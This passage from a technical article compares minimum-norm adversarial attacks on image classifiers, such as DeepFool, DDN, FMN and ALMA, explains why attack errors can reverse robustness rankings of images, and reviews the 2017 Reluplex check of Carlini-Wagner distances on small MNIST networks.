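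With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six ordinary PGD variants on 32 of 43 models. But it is still a fixed-budget attack, and its original version needs the same search over budgets to produce a distance.

### DeepFool

DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point and uses the exact formula for linear classifiers. For every rival class, it computes the margin m over that class and the gradient w of this margin. In ℓ2 the estimated distance to the boundary with that class is m/‖w‖. DeepFool picks the smallest of these estimates and takes the step

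−(m/‖w‖²) · w,

which leads straight to the estimated boundary. It then computes new gradients and repeats this until the prediction changes. Because the steps can converge to a point exactly on the boundary, the method multiplies the total change by 1.02 to push the image over. The reported distance is the length of this total, which is usually less than the sum of the lengths of the separate steps.

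For a linear classifier without pixel limits, the first step gives the exact smallest perturbation, and the overshoot makes it 2% longer. For other norms, the method uses the dual norm, as in the linear formula.

A small example shows what happens when the boundary is curved. Let a and b be the changes to two pixels, ignore the limits on their values, and let the margin over the only rival class be

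m = 5 − 2a − b + a²/4 − b²/2.

At the original image, a and b are both 0 and the margin is 5. The slopes are −2 and −1, so the squared length of the gradient is 5.

1. DeepFool moves by (5/5) · (2, 1), to a = 2 and b = 1. A linear margin would now be zero, but the real one is 0.5.
2. The slopes at the new point are −1 and −2, so the next step is (0.5/5) · (1, 2), which leads to a = 2.1 and b = 1.2. The margin is now about −0.02, and the search stops.

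The total change has length 2.419, or 2.467 after the overshoot. The nearest point on the boundary is at about a = 0.97 and b = 1.76, which is 2.005 from the original image, so DeepFool's final distance overestimates the minimum by 23%. At the second step, b had become the more effective pixel to change, but the search had already moved 2 units along a. DeepFool takes the shortest step from its current point, and nothing pulls it back towards the original image.

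Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the method as greedy and say it is not guaranteed to find the smallest change, although they believe its results are good approximations. They compare it to Newton's method for finding the zeros of a function, which explains why it needs few steps. It accepts any zero of the margin, which may not be the closest one.

DeepFool also does not enforce the limits on pixel values. Clipping the final image makes it valid but can move it back across the boundary. Papernot and colleagues note that the attack has no targeted version and that their implementation lets the user set how many classes to test. Testing fewer classes reduces the number of gradients to compute on ImageNet, which has many classes, but it can leave out the class with the nearest boundary.

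Two later attacks continue after they reach the boundary. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) uses a similar linear approximation but stays within the pixel limits and adds a backward step towards the original image. The Brendel & Bethge attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and follows the boundary towards the original. Both solve a fairly compute-intensive optimisation problem at each step.

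### DDN: a radius that shrinks and grows

Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN), the ℓ2 attack by Rony and colleagues, replaces the Carlini-Wagner penalty with a radius ε that changes during the run. Each iteration does the following:

1. If the current image is misclassified, multiply ε by 1 − γ. Otherwise, multiply it by 1 + γ.
2. Take a step of length α along the gradient of cross-entropy.
3. Rescale the total change to length exactly ε, and clip the pixels to the valid range.

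The attack scales the gradient to length 1, so the gradient sets only the direction of the step. This keeps the step size from growing with the cross-entropy gradient, which can increase by orders of magnitude on the way to the decision boundary. The radius depends only on whether the last image fooled the model, so the attack doesn't need to search for a constant c. It returns the smallest perturbation that fooled the model at any iteration.

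On the two-pixel example, the cross-entropy gradient points in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, as it always does with two classes. The trace below uses γ = 0.1 and α = 1, and starts with a radius of 2 instead of the usual 1 to save a few steps. (The pseudocode in the original paper adds each step to an unscaled running total, but the text starts from the rescaled point. The trace follows the text.)

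| Iteration | Radius | Change (a, b) | Margin | Misclassified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.200 | (1.97, 0.98) | 0.56 | no |
| 2 | 2.420 | (1.91, 1.48) | −0.49 | yes |
| 3 | 2.178 | (1.51, 1.57) | −0.26 | yes |
| 4 | 1.960 | (1.21, 1.54) | 0.22 | no |

The first iteration goes in the same direction as DeepFool's first step. After that, each rescaling reduces a while the gradient adds more to b, so the perturbation turns towards the nearest part of the boundary. By the third iteration, DDN has a distance of 2.178, smaller than DeepFool's 2.467. The fourth iteration must fail because its radius is below the minimal distance of 2.005.

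Successes and failures then alternate for a while, and each pair multiplies the radius by 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. The next successes are at 2.156 and 2.135, and by iteration 19 the best is about 2.01. Rony and colleagues describe this slow decrease as a finer search for the best norm. It also makes the accuracy of the reported distance depend on γ and on the number of iterations left after the first success.

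DDN can fail to reach a distant boundary in a short run. If the minimal distance is 10 and the radius starts at 1, DDN needs at least 48 increases with γ = 0.05 before it can succeed, and 232 with γ = 0.01. It can also keep oscillating around one part of the boundary while a closer part lies in a different direction.

### Fast Minimum-Norm

DDN always puts the image on the edge of the allowed region, which makes it harder to explore nearby points and find a good direction in norms such as ℓ0 and ℓ1. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduced FMN, which keeps DDN's changing radius but lets the perturbation lie anywhere within it. FMN works in the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

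Until FMN finds its first adversarial example, it sets the radius to

ε = size of the current change + margin/(dual norm of the gradient).

This is DeepFool's linear distance estimate. In the two-pixel example, the first radius is 5/√5, or about 2.24, the length of DeepFool's first step. *HO-FMN* (2024), a paper on tuning the attack's settings, describes a version that starts with an infinite radius instead, so that the radius doesn't limit how far the attack can explore in its first steps.

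After the first success, FMN works more like DDN. When the current image is misclassified, it multiplies the radius ε by 1 − γ, or sets ε to the best distance so far if that is smaller. Otherwise, it multiplies ε by 1 + γ. The factor γ shrinks over the run along a cosine curve, so the oscillations around the boundary die down, and the step size shrinks in the same way.

At each step, FMN changes the image to lower the logit margin, then projects the result onto the current region. For ℓ∞, the projection clips each pixel's change. For ℓ0, it keeps the ε largest changes and sets the rest to zero. FMN returns the smallest successful change it found.

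Pintor and colleagues say that FMN tends to reach a good local optimum quickly if the steps become small enough and the run is long enough. A local optimum is a boundary point closer to the original image than the boundary points around it, but another part of the boundary may be closer still. FMN can also start from an image of another class, using a ten-step binary search between that image and the original to find a first point near the boundary. Different starting images can lead to different local optima.

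### Adjusting the penalty during the run

A primal-dual attack keeps the Carlini-Wagner penalty but speeds up the search for its weight, c, by changing c after every step rather than running a complete optimisation for each value. It raises c while the model still classifies the image correctly and lowers it once the image crosses the decision boundary.

Matyasko and Chau describe the search for the smallest adversarial perturbation as a game between two players. One changes the image to minimise a weighted sum of the distance and a smooth loss on the margin m, log(1 + eᵐ). The other changes the weights in that sum, based only on whether the prediction is wrong. The attack saves the smallest successful change it finds. In their experiments it ran for 500 iterations, while Carlini-Wagner ran for nine binary-search rounds of up to 10,000 iterations each on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

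This basic version, PDGD, needs a norm with a useful gradient. A second version, PDPGD, takes a gradient step on the loss alone and then reduces the change with a *proximal operator*, a formula that trades off a smaller norm against staying close to the current point. For the ℓ1 norm, the operator moves every pixel's change towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.1, changes of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.05 become 0.4, −0.2 and 0.

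The ℓ∞ operator solves the problem that forced Carlini and Wagner to use a threshold τ. With a weight of 0.1, it reduces changes of 0.5 and 0.499 to 0.4495 each in one step.

The augmented-Lagrangian attack, ALMA, also updates its penalty as it runs. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, adapted it from a standard method for constrained optimisation. That method nearly completes an optimisation before each penalty update, which they found too slow for attacks, so ALMA updates the image and the penalty together. The penalty multiplier μ rises while the image is correctly classified and falls afterwards. A second parameter makes the penalty steeper if the attack has found no adversarial example and the loss has stopped improving.

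Without smoothing, μ tends to jump, and each jump makes the search favour misclassification over a small distance. ALMA therefore uses a moving average of μ. For one MNIST image, this reduced the reported ℓ2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71. Both runs attacked the same model and image, for which the minimal distance is at most 1.71, so the attack without averaging overestimated it by at least 24%. Because ALMA needs no projection onto a ball, it also works with measures of visual difference that are not ordinary norms, such as the colour-difference formula CIEDE2000.

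### The minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD

In 2026, Scionis and colleagues combined Auto-PGD with FMN's moving radius. Their attack, APGDmin, finds an ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance in one run, without a separate search over budgets.

APGDmin takes its first radius from the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. The radius shrinks towards the smallest distance found so far after a success and grows after a failure, and the step size changes in proportion to it. Like Auto-PGD, APGDmin can halve the step at checkpoints, but it restarts from the best adversarial example found so far. The ℓ1 version uses sparse steps without momentum, and its projection enforces the radius and the pixel limits together.

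### Losses, norms and stopping points

The table includes the ℓ2 version of Carlini-Wagner for comparison. "Margin" means the logit margin. The last column gives one common way each attack can miss a smaller perturbation.

| Attack | Loss | Norms | What is searched | Where it can stop too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | margin with a floor | ℓ2 | the image, for each of several values of c | at a local minimum for every c it tries |
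| Fast gradient sign | cross-entropy | ℓ∞ | ε along one fixed direction | at the first crossing on that line, or a later one |
| BIM and PGD | usually cross-entropy | ℓ∞, ℓ2; PGD also ℓ1, ℓ0 | the image within ε, then ε | at a budget just above one where the search failed |
| Auto-PGD | cross-entropy or DLR | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | the image within ε, then ε | at a budget just above one where the search failed |
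| DeepFool | margin over each rival class | ℓ2, ℓ∞ and others | successive linear boundaries | at the first change of prediction |
| DDN | cross-entropy | ℓ2 | direction and radius | around one local part of the boundary |
| FMN | margin | all four | the image and its radius | at a local optimum, once the steps become small |
| PDGD and PDPGD | logistic loss on the margin | ℓ2; PDPGD all four | the image and the penalty weight | at a local optimum, or before the weight settles |
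| ALMA | rescaled margin (DLR) | ℓ1, ℓ2 and visual measures | the image and the penalty multiplier | when the iterations run out while μ is still changing |
| APGDmin | cross-entropy or DLR | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | the image and its radius | near its best example, after a restart there with a small step |

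## Why two attacks can put the same examples in a different order

Overestimating every distance by the same factor, as DeepFool's 2% overshoot does, or by the same amount does not change the order of the images. The order can change when the errors are specific to individual images, for example when an attack finds the nearest boundary for one image but misses it for another.

### How large an error it takes to reverse a pair

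Suppose an attack never overestimates by more than a factor of 1 + η, so that η = 0.1 means at most 10% too high. Let two images have minimal distances d₁ < d₂ and attack distances a₁ and a₂. If the attack reverses the pair, then a₁ > a₂, and

(1 + η)·d₁ ≥ a₁ > a₂ ≥ d₂.

The first inequality is the assumption about the attack, and the last holds because an attack distance is never below the minimal distance. Together they give d₂/d₁ < 1 + η, so the attack can reverse only pairs whose minimal distances differ by less than this factor. With η = 0.1, it can swap images with minimal distances of 1.00 and 1.09 by returning 1.10 and 1.09, but not images with minimal distances of 1.00 and 1.20.

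The same inequalities also show what attack distances reveal about the order of the minimal distances, which is more useful in practice because the minimal distances are usually unknown. If an attack stays within η and its distances for two examples differ by more than a factor of 1 + η, it orders them correctly. If two attacks both stay within η but order a pair differently, at least one of them is wrong, so the pair's minimal distances must be within a factor of 1 + η of each other.

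For ranking, the spread of an attack's errors matters more than their size. An attack whose estimates are always 50% to 55% too high can reverse two examples only if their true smallest perturbations differ by less than a factor of 1.55/1.50, or about 1.03. It therefore ranks examples more reliably than an attack whose estimates are 0 to 10% too high, which can reverse examples that differ by up to a factor of 1.10.

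The share of pairs that could be reversed also depends on how widely the images' minimal distances vary. Suppose these distances are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and η is 0.1. About 8% of pairs are close enough to be reversed if the distances run from 1 to 10, and about 26% if they run only from 1 to 2. An attack that orders one set of images well can therefore do badly on another set whose minimal distances are more alike.

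An average overestimate gives no such guarantee. If an attack is exact on 99 images and overestimates one by 500%, its average overestimate is 5%. If that image's minimal distance is 1, its measured distance is 6, which puts it behind every image whose distance lies between 1 and 6. A percentile is a little better, because if 95% of the images are within η, the bound holds for all pairs within that 95%, which are about 90% of all pairs.

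### A local minimum

In a one-dimensional example, an input A can change only by an amount δ along a line. To the right, its margin falls steadily from 1 at δ = 0 to zero at δ = 1.0. To the left, the margin first rises to 1.1 at δ = −0.1 and then falls to zero at δ = −0.5, so the minimal distance is 0.5. Gradient descent from A follows the local slope to the right and ends at a distance of 1.0. A run that starts at δ = −0.2 is already past the peak, so it goes left and ends at a distance of 0.5.

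A second input, B, has its nearest boundary at 0.8, and both runs find it.

| Input | Minimal distance | Descent from the input | With a restart at −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Plain descent makes B look easier to attack than A, and adding the restart reverses the order. This fits the bound, since plain descent overestimates A's minimal distance by a factor of 2, while the two minimal distances differ by a factor of only 1.6.

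With random starts, two runs of the same attack can put the same examples in different orders. Suppose each run begins at one random point between −1 and 1, and the input stays misclassified everywhere to the left of −0.5. The starting point falls on the left side of the hump 45% of the time, so two runs with different random seeds put A and B in different orders about half the time (2 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 49.5%). If each run starts from five random points and keeps the best result, it misses the closer boundary 5% of the time, and the orders from two runs differ in just under 10% of cases.

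Keeping the smaller of two attack distances for each image never makes a distance less accurate, but it can make a correct ranking wrong. For example, if two images have minimal distances of 1.0 and 1.2, one attack might return 1.5 and 1.8, which is the correct order, and another might return 1.5 and 1.2. Keeping the smaller value for each image gives 1.5 and 1.2, which reverses the order.

### A change of norm

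Two measurements can also disagree when both are exact. The table applies the formula for linear classifiers to two inputs, P and Q, each with two pixels. P and Q could lie in different linear regions of the same network.

| Input | Weights | Margin | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | 1 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| Q | (1, 1) | 1.7 | 1.7/√2 = 1.20 | 1.7/2 = 0.85 |

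P is closer than Q to its boundary in ℓ2, but Q is closer in ℓ∞. In ℓ∞, the second pixel can change as much as the first without increasing the size of the perturbation. This doesn't reduce P's distance, because only one of its pixels affects its margin, but it reduces Q's distance a lot. Extra steps and restarts cannot remove this disagreement, because both distances are correct.

For any model and any image with n pixel values, the minimal ℓ2 distance is between 1 and √n times the minimal ℓ∞ distance. The argument for the bound then works with √n in place of 1 + η. MNIST images have 784 pixel values, so √n is 28, and exact ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances can in principle give opposite orders for any two images whose ℓ∞ distances are within a factor of 28.

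Running an attack in one norm and measuring its result in another is also risky. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the ℓ1 budget fixed and capped the change to any single pixel value. For Auto-PGD on one CIFAR-10 network, a cap of 16/255 lowered the median largest change by 80%, while the attack kept 96% of its successes. The largest change in an ℓ1 attack's result therefore depends heavily on how the attack spread the budget, and is a poor measure of the image's ℓ∞ distance.

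### Different wrong classes

Some attacks target the runner-up class, and others try many classes or accept whichever they reach. Suppose one image is 1.0 from its boundary with the runner-up and 0.6 from its boundary with a third class, while a second image's nearest boundary is with its runner-up, at 0.8. An attack that targets only the runner-up returns 1.0 for the first image and 0.8 for the second. One that tries every class returns 0.6 and 0.8, which reverses their order.

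*Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports that in trained networks, too, many perturbed images end up in a class other than the one with the smallest margin.

How much it helps to aim at particular classes seems to depend on the norm. Scionis and colleagues used a greedy algorithm to divide 12,000 queries among attacks, adding whichever run brought the most improvement per query. In ℓ2, the algorithm gave 4,700 queries to runs aimed at a chosen class and 4,000 to random restarts. In ℓ∞, it gave only 100 to targeted runs and 8,700 to restarts. (No single run could use more than 1,000 queries, so part of the budget had to go to extra runs of some kind.)

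### Different losses

*Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) made an early direct comparison. It took only the loss from each of several attacks and used it in the same simple update, on 1,000 ImageNet images and one network. One experiment multiplied every gradient by the same constant, and the other rescaled the gradients so that every step changed the image by the same total amount. The table gives the average number of steps before the prediction switched to the target class.

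| Loss | Same multiplier | Same change per step |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 114 | 55 |
| Sign of the cross-entropy gradient | 80 | 116 |
| Target logit alone | 134 | 80 |
| Carlini-Wagner loss | 126 | 95 |

The sign method went from fastest to slowest, because its apparent speed came from larger steps. Cross-entropy needed the least total ℓ2 change, whereas in Carlini and Wagner's 2016 test it gave distances about 25% larger than the logit loss did. The two experiments measured different things. Carlini and Wagner ran a complete attack that keeps reducing the distance after it succeeds. Ozbulak and colleagues used no distance penalty, measured the change when the prediction first switched, and set the confidence parameter κ to 20 for the Carlini-Wagner loss. A loss that reaches the boundary efficiently is not necessarily the best for finding the nearest point on it.

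Losses can disagree even when the attack optimises both of them perfectly. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) gives an example with two pixels and three classes. For changes η₁ and η₂ to the pixels, the logits are

1 − η₂ for the correct class, and −η₁ and η₁ for its two rivals.

Raising one rival lowers the other by the same amount. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary targets one rival and changes both pixels by ½, so its ℓ2 length is 0.71. With a budget of 0.8, maximising the margin loss therefore finds an adversarial example. Cross-entropy, however, depends on both rivals together, and at this budget its maximum is at η₁ = 0 and η₂ = 0.8, where the logits are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the prediction is still correct. For every budget below 1, the maximum is also at η₁ = 0 and the prediction stays correct, so a search over budgets that maximised cross-entropy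 perfectly would report 1.0, an overestimate of 41%. Restarts would not fix this, because the attack already maximises its loss.

The two losses can also rank inputs to the same model in opposite orders. For an input with pixel values 5 and −6.13 (the example has no pixel limits), one rival class scores so low that it hardly affects cross-entropy, and both losses give a distance of about 0.80. Cross-entropy ranks this input as easier to attack than the earlier input, while the margin loss ranks it as harder.

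On trained networks, which loss works better depends on the model. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran PGD for 100 steps, changing only the loss. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that three defended models still classified correctly under each loss, and under the much longer AutoAttack, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

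| Defence | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.1% | 40.1% | 39.8% |
| MMA training | 47.7% | 48.7% | 39.8% |
| YOPO | 46.1% | 47.0% | 44.8% |

The level-sets model looks by far the most robust of the three when attacked with cross-entropy, but the least robust when attacked with the Carlini-Wagner loss. For at least 39% of the images, the attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss found an adversarial example within the budget and the attack with cross-entropy did not. Yu and colleagues attribute this to rounding errors in very small gradients, a form of gradient masking. On the other two models, cross-entropy was slightly stronger, and for MMA training both losses missed many adversarial examples that AutoAttack found. These counts all use a budget of 8/255, so they show that the choice of loss changes which images are found to have an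 adversarial example within that distance, but not how much the measured distances differ.

Ranking by loss instead of by distance creates a further problem. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) proved that worst-case loss always orders models by worst-case error only if the loss is the same for all correct predictions of a class and higher, by a fixed amount, for all wrong ones. Cross-entropy, the margin and DLR do not meet this condition. Cross-entropy, for example, keeps falling as a correct prediction becomes more confident, although the error stays at zero. Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 models that cross-entropy and the error rate put in opposite orders. Their theorem is about models, but the reasoning also applies to single images, because a confident prediction can still be close to the boundary.

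### Stopping rules, budget grids and step counts

An attack that runs for a fixed number of steps may converge on one image while still improving on another. Suppose two images have minimal distances of 0.8 and 1.0. After 100 steps, the attack has reached 1.2 on the first and is still improving, but it has already settled at 1.0 on the second. After 1,000 steps, it reaches 0.8 on the first, which reverses their order.

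Attacks also differ in what makes them stop. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compared six attacks on six network architectures. DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and Square (which uses random search instead of gradients) stopped about where the class changed. PGD and Auto-PGD continued to the limit of their budget and pushed the logits far past the boundary. Ranking images by the size of the change from a single PGD run is therefore meaningless.

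Searching over budgets solves that problem, but a coarse grid produces ties. With budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 (in units of 1/255), images whose smallest adversarial perturbations are 2.1, 3.0 and 3.9 all receive a distance of 4. If 1,000 images fall evenly into ten budget levels, about 10% of all pairs are tied. A perfect attack would never reverse the order of two images, but a real attack can, because one failure can move an image up a level. If the attack fails at budget 2 on an image at 1.5 but succeeds on an image at 1.9, the first gets a distance of 4 and the second gets 2.

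Some researchers count steps instead of measuring the perturbation's length. GAIRAT, a training method that gives more weight to images near the boundary, estimates their closeness by the smallest number of PGD steps that changes the prediction. *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* criticizes this count because it depends heavily on the path, and a winding path takes more steps than a straight one to the same point. In Ozbulak and colleagues' experiments, where every step made the same amount of change, attacks took an average of 95 steps with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 80 with the target logit. The Carlini-Wagner loss still produced a smaller total change on average, because steps in different directions partly cancel.

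*Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021) proposes replacing the count with the difference between the probability of the correct class and the highest other probability. This difference doesn't depend on a path, but like the logit margin, it isn't a distance.

### Telling the causes apart

A researcher can test for most of these causes by changing one part of the procedure and keeping the rest fixed.

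| Possible cause | What to change | What points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | run both attacks in the same norm | the orders now agree |
| Random starts | rerun one attack with new seeds | it disagrees with itself about as often as with the other attack |
| Local minimum | start one attack near the other's closer example | it stays there and returns the smaller distance |
| Wrong class | aim at the class the other attack reached | the distance falls to the other attack's |
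| Loss | swap only the loss | the disagreement disappears |
| Early stopping | allow ten times as many steps | the distance keeps falling |
| Coarse grid | add budgets between the existing ones | the ties break up |
| Step counts | measure the length of the final change | the order changes |

The rerun with new seeds should come first, because it shows how much disagreement to expect from chance alone. The test for a local minimum resembles one in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017), which found that gradient descent reached the true minimum after a small push towards it. If the attack instead moves away to a more distant example, its loss or penalty is the more likely cause of the disagreement. Some causes overlap, because the boundary with a neglected class is often also a local minimum that the attack missed, so either a targeted run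 or a lucky restart may find it.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) propose six automatic checks in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. The checks flag an attack if the gradient is zero, if the loss jumps around under tiny random changes, or if the code found an adversarial example but failed to return it. They also flag an attack if its best loss was still improving by at least 1% of its range over the last ten steps, if it fools a stand-in model but not the real one, or if it fails even with no limit on the perturbation's size.

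These checks are designed to detect attacks that fail to find an adversarial example, so they can miss an attack that finds one farther away than the nearest. Input A passes all six checks, even though descent from A with a budget of 0.6 misses an adversarial example at 0.5. The gradient is fine, the loss has settled at the edge of the budget, and without a budget the attack succeeds at 1.0. Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may still succeed when no check detects a problem.

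Another test uses the fact that a tighter constraint cannot make the best possible attack stronger. When Shirian and colleagues capped each pixel value's change at 4/255, Auto-PGD's success rate on one ImageNet model rose from 63.5% to 67.25%. The uncapped attack could have used any change the capped one did, so it must have missed adversarial examples for at least 3.75% of the images. The same reasoning works across norms. If an ℓ2 attack finds an adversarial change whose largest entry is 0.03, and the smallest change an ℓ∞ attack finds for the same image has a largest entry of 0.04, the ℓ∞ attack has overestimated the minimum by at least a third.

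These tests can expose an overestimate, but they cannot prove that the new order is right. The restart shows that A's minimal distance is at most 0.5. If B's 0.8 came only from attacks, B might still have a boundary at 0.4 that neither attack found. To confirm the new order, a researcher needs a proof that no change to B of size 0.5 or less succeeds.

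## The 2017 check of Carlini-Wagner distances against proven minima

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) obtained proven minimal distances for two small networks and compared them with distances from the Carlini-Wagner attack. Their study appeared as both *Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples* and *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. Carlini had co-designed the attack, and the other three authors had helped build Reluplex, the solver used to check it.

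### How Reluplex rules out a closer example

Reluplex takes a network, an image, a distance δ and a target class. It either returns an image within δ of the original that the network puts in the target class, or proves that none exists.

*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows how to write most of this problem as linear equations and inequalities. In ℓ∞, the distance limit gives each pixel a lower and an upper bound. Each weighted sum in the network is an equation, and the target class wins if its logit is at least as high as each of the others. Only the ReLUs are not linear, and they have too many on/off combinations to check one by one.

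Reluplex avoids most of them by putting off the ReLUs. It represents each ReLU by two variables, its input and its output, and at first ignores the link between them. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, looks for values that satisfy all the other constraints. If none exist, the full problem has no solution either. If it finds some, Reluplex looks for pairs that break the rule output = max(0, input) and adjusts their values. When a pair keeps breaking the rule (five times in the *Reluplex* experiments), the solver splits the problem into one case with the unit on and one with it off. The proof is complete when every case has ended in a contradiction.

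Here is a small example. A single pixel changes by d, with no limit on its value, and the margin over the target class is

m = 1 − max(0, d) − 2·max(0, −d).

The margin reaches zero at d = 1 and at d = −0.5, so the minimal distance is 0.5. Suppose we want to prove that no change of size 0.4 or less brings the margin to zero.

1. With the links ignored, the solver can leave d at 0 and set the first ReLU's output to 1. The margin is then zero, but the output should have been 0, so this isn't a real solution.
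2. Since d lies between −0.4 and 0.4, neither output can exceed 0.4. The margin is therefore at least 1 − 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.2, which doesn't settle the matter.
3. The solver splits on the first ReLU. If it is on, d is zero or positive, so the second ReLU outputs 0 and the margin is at least 0.6.
4. If the first ReLU is off, d is zero or negative, and the margin is at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

Neither case allows a margin of zero, which completes the proof. One split was enough for both ReLUs, because fixing the first also fixed the second. Similarly, *Reluplex* reports that on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs, splitting on about 10% of them often fixed all the rest.

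The algorithm behind these proofs is sound in theory, but the program uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, which *Reluplex* acknowledges does not guarantee soundness. The program checks its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 simplex steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Carlini and colleagues measured distances only to the nearest thousandth, so rounding is unlikely to have affected their results much.

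### From yes-or-no answers to a distance

Reluplex tests one distance at a time, so Carlini and colleagues found the minimum by binary search, starting with the interval from zero to the attack distance. Each adversarial example that Reluplex finds lowers the upper end of the interval, and each proof that none exists within the tested distance raises the lower end. The search stops when the interval is no wider than 0.001.

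The table follows this procedure for an invented image with an attack distance of 0.042 and a minimal distance of 0.038.

| Query | Distance tested | Adversarial example? | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | no | 0.0210 to 0.0420 |
| 2 | 0.0315 | no | 0.0315 to 0.0420 |
| 3 | 0.0368 | no | 0.0368 to 0.0420 |
| 4 | 0.0394 | yes | 0.0368 to 0.0394 |
| 5 | 0.0381 | yes | 0.0368 to 0.0381 |
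| 6 | 0.0374 | no | 0.0374 to 0.0381 |

The procedure reports the upper end, 0.0381. The reported value can be up to 0.001 too high, which is 2.6% of a distance of 0.038 and 0.5% of a distance of 0.2.

When Reluplex reports that no adversarial example exists within a given distance, that result is a proof, unlike a failed attack, so the search can discard all smaller distances. Because each query may take hours, Carlini and colleagues started from the distance the attack had found, which gave them a short interval to search.

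### Two networks and 360 runs

The first network was an ordinary classifier for MNIST digits, with about 20,000 weights, 24 units in each hidden layer and an accuracy of 97%. The second had the same design, but Carlini and colleagues trained it on adversarial examples from PGD. They picked 10 test images arbitrarily and targeted all nine wrong classes for each image, in both ℓ1 and ℓ∞, which gave 90 runs for each combination of network and norm.

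The ℓ1 runs were harder for the solver, Reluplex, which originally handled only ℓ∞. For ℓ1, Carlini and colleagues wrote the size of each pixel's change as |z| = ReLU(2z) − z. This adds one ReLU for each of the 784 pixels to a network that has fewer than 100. The ℓ1 distances are also much larger, so reaching a precision of 0.001 takes more queries.

Only 189 of the 360 runs finished. The table gives the results for those.

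| Network and norm | Finished | Mean attack distance | Mean proven distance | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues call the attack's results near-optimal, but exclude the ordinary network in ℓ1 because so few runs finished. They don't say which distance the percentages are relative to. They conclude that the attack comes within 6.6% to 13% of the optimum, which fits if the percentages in the last column are relative to the attack distance. In that case, a reduction of 11.6% corresponds to an overestimate of about 13%.

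The last column averages the percentage reductions from individual runs, so it can differ from the percentage difference between the two means beside it. On the adversarially trained network in ℓ∞, the means differ by only 8.5%, but the average reduction is 11.6%. This can only happen if the percentage error tended to be larger for runs with small attack distances. Small distances mark the most fragile predictions, so this is a problem for anyone trying to find them.

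The ordinary network's 52 ℓ∞ runs that timed out had a mean attack distance of about 0.078, calculated from the published averages, which is nearly twice that of the finished runs. The other three groups show the same pattern. The proven minima therefore come mostly from the closer adversarial examples, and the attack's error on the more distant ones is largely unknown.

Carlini and colleagues also average over all 90 runs, using the smallest distance found before the timeout when a run did not finish. For the ordinary network in ℓ∞, this lowers the average reduction to 6.0%. That figure makes the attack look better than the evidence supports, because a run that times out early shows little or no reduction even if the attack's distance was far from the minimum.

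Reluplex finished far more often on the adversarially trained network, although its distances were longer and took more queries to find. To test whether this network made less use of its ReLUs' nonlinearity, Carlini and colleagues counted how many ReLUs switched on or off between each image and its adversarial example. They found no significant difference between the networks and left the matter open.

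### Errors that belong to the image

The overestimate averaged 13% but varied widely between runs. In many cases the proven minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the best distance the attack found, an overestimate of 43% or 67%. This happened because gradient descent first moved away from the closest adversarial example and then settled in a local minimum at a more distant one.

When the attack did badly on an image for one target class, it often did badly on the same image for many others. On the adversarially trained network in ℓ∞, the proven distances for the digit 9 were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's. Carlini and colleagues looked at the most extreme cases and found that descent had started in the wrong direction for most of the targets. This is plausible because all nine searches start from the same pixels and try to lower the logit of the original class.

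For ranking images, errors shared across targets are worse than independent ones because averaging doesn't reduce them. If each target's error had a standard deviation of 12%, averaging over nine targets would cut it to 4% if the errors were independent, but would leave it at 12% if all nine targets shared the same error.

Taking the smallest of the nine distances doesn't help either, because if every target's distance is at least 27% too long, so is the smallest. The attack could then rank the image of the 9 as safer than an image whose minimal distance is up to 27% longer.

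Ten images are enough to show that such errors exist, but too few to show how often they change a ranking. Errors recur within an image, so the 90 runs in each group are not independent. Even with perfect data on all ten images, a rank correlation of 0.8 between attack and proven distances would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.95. Carlini and colleagues say that their results hold only for the networks and inputs they tested, and results from a network with fewer than 100 hidden units may not carry over to one with millions.

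### Comparing two networks instead of two images

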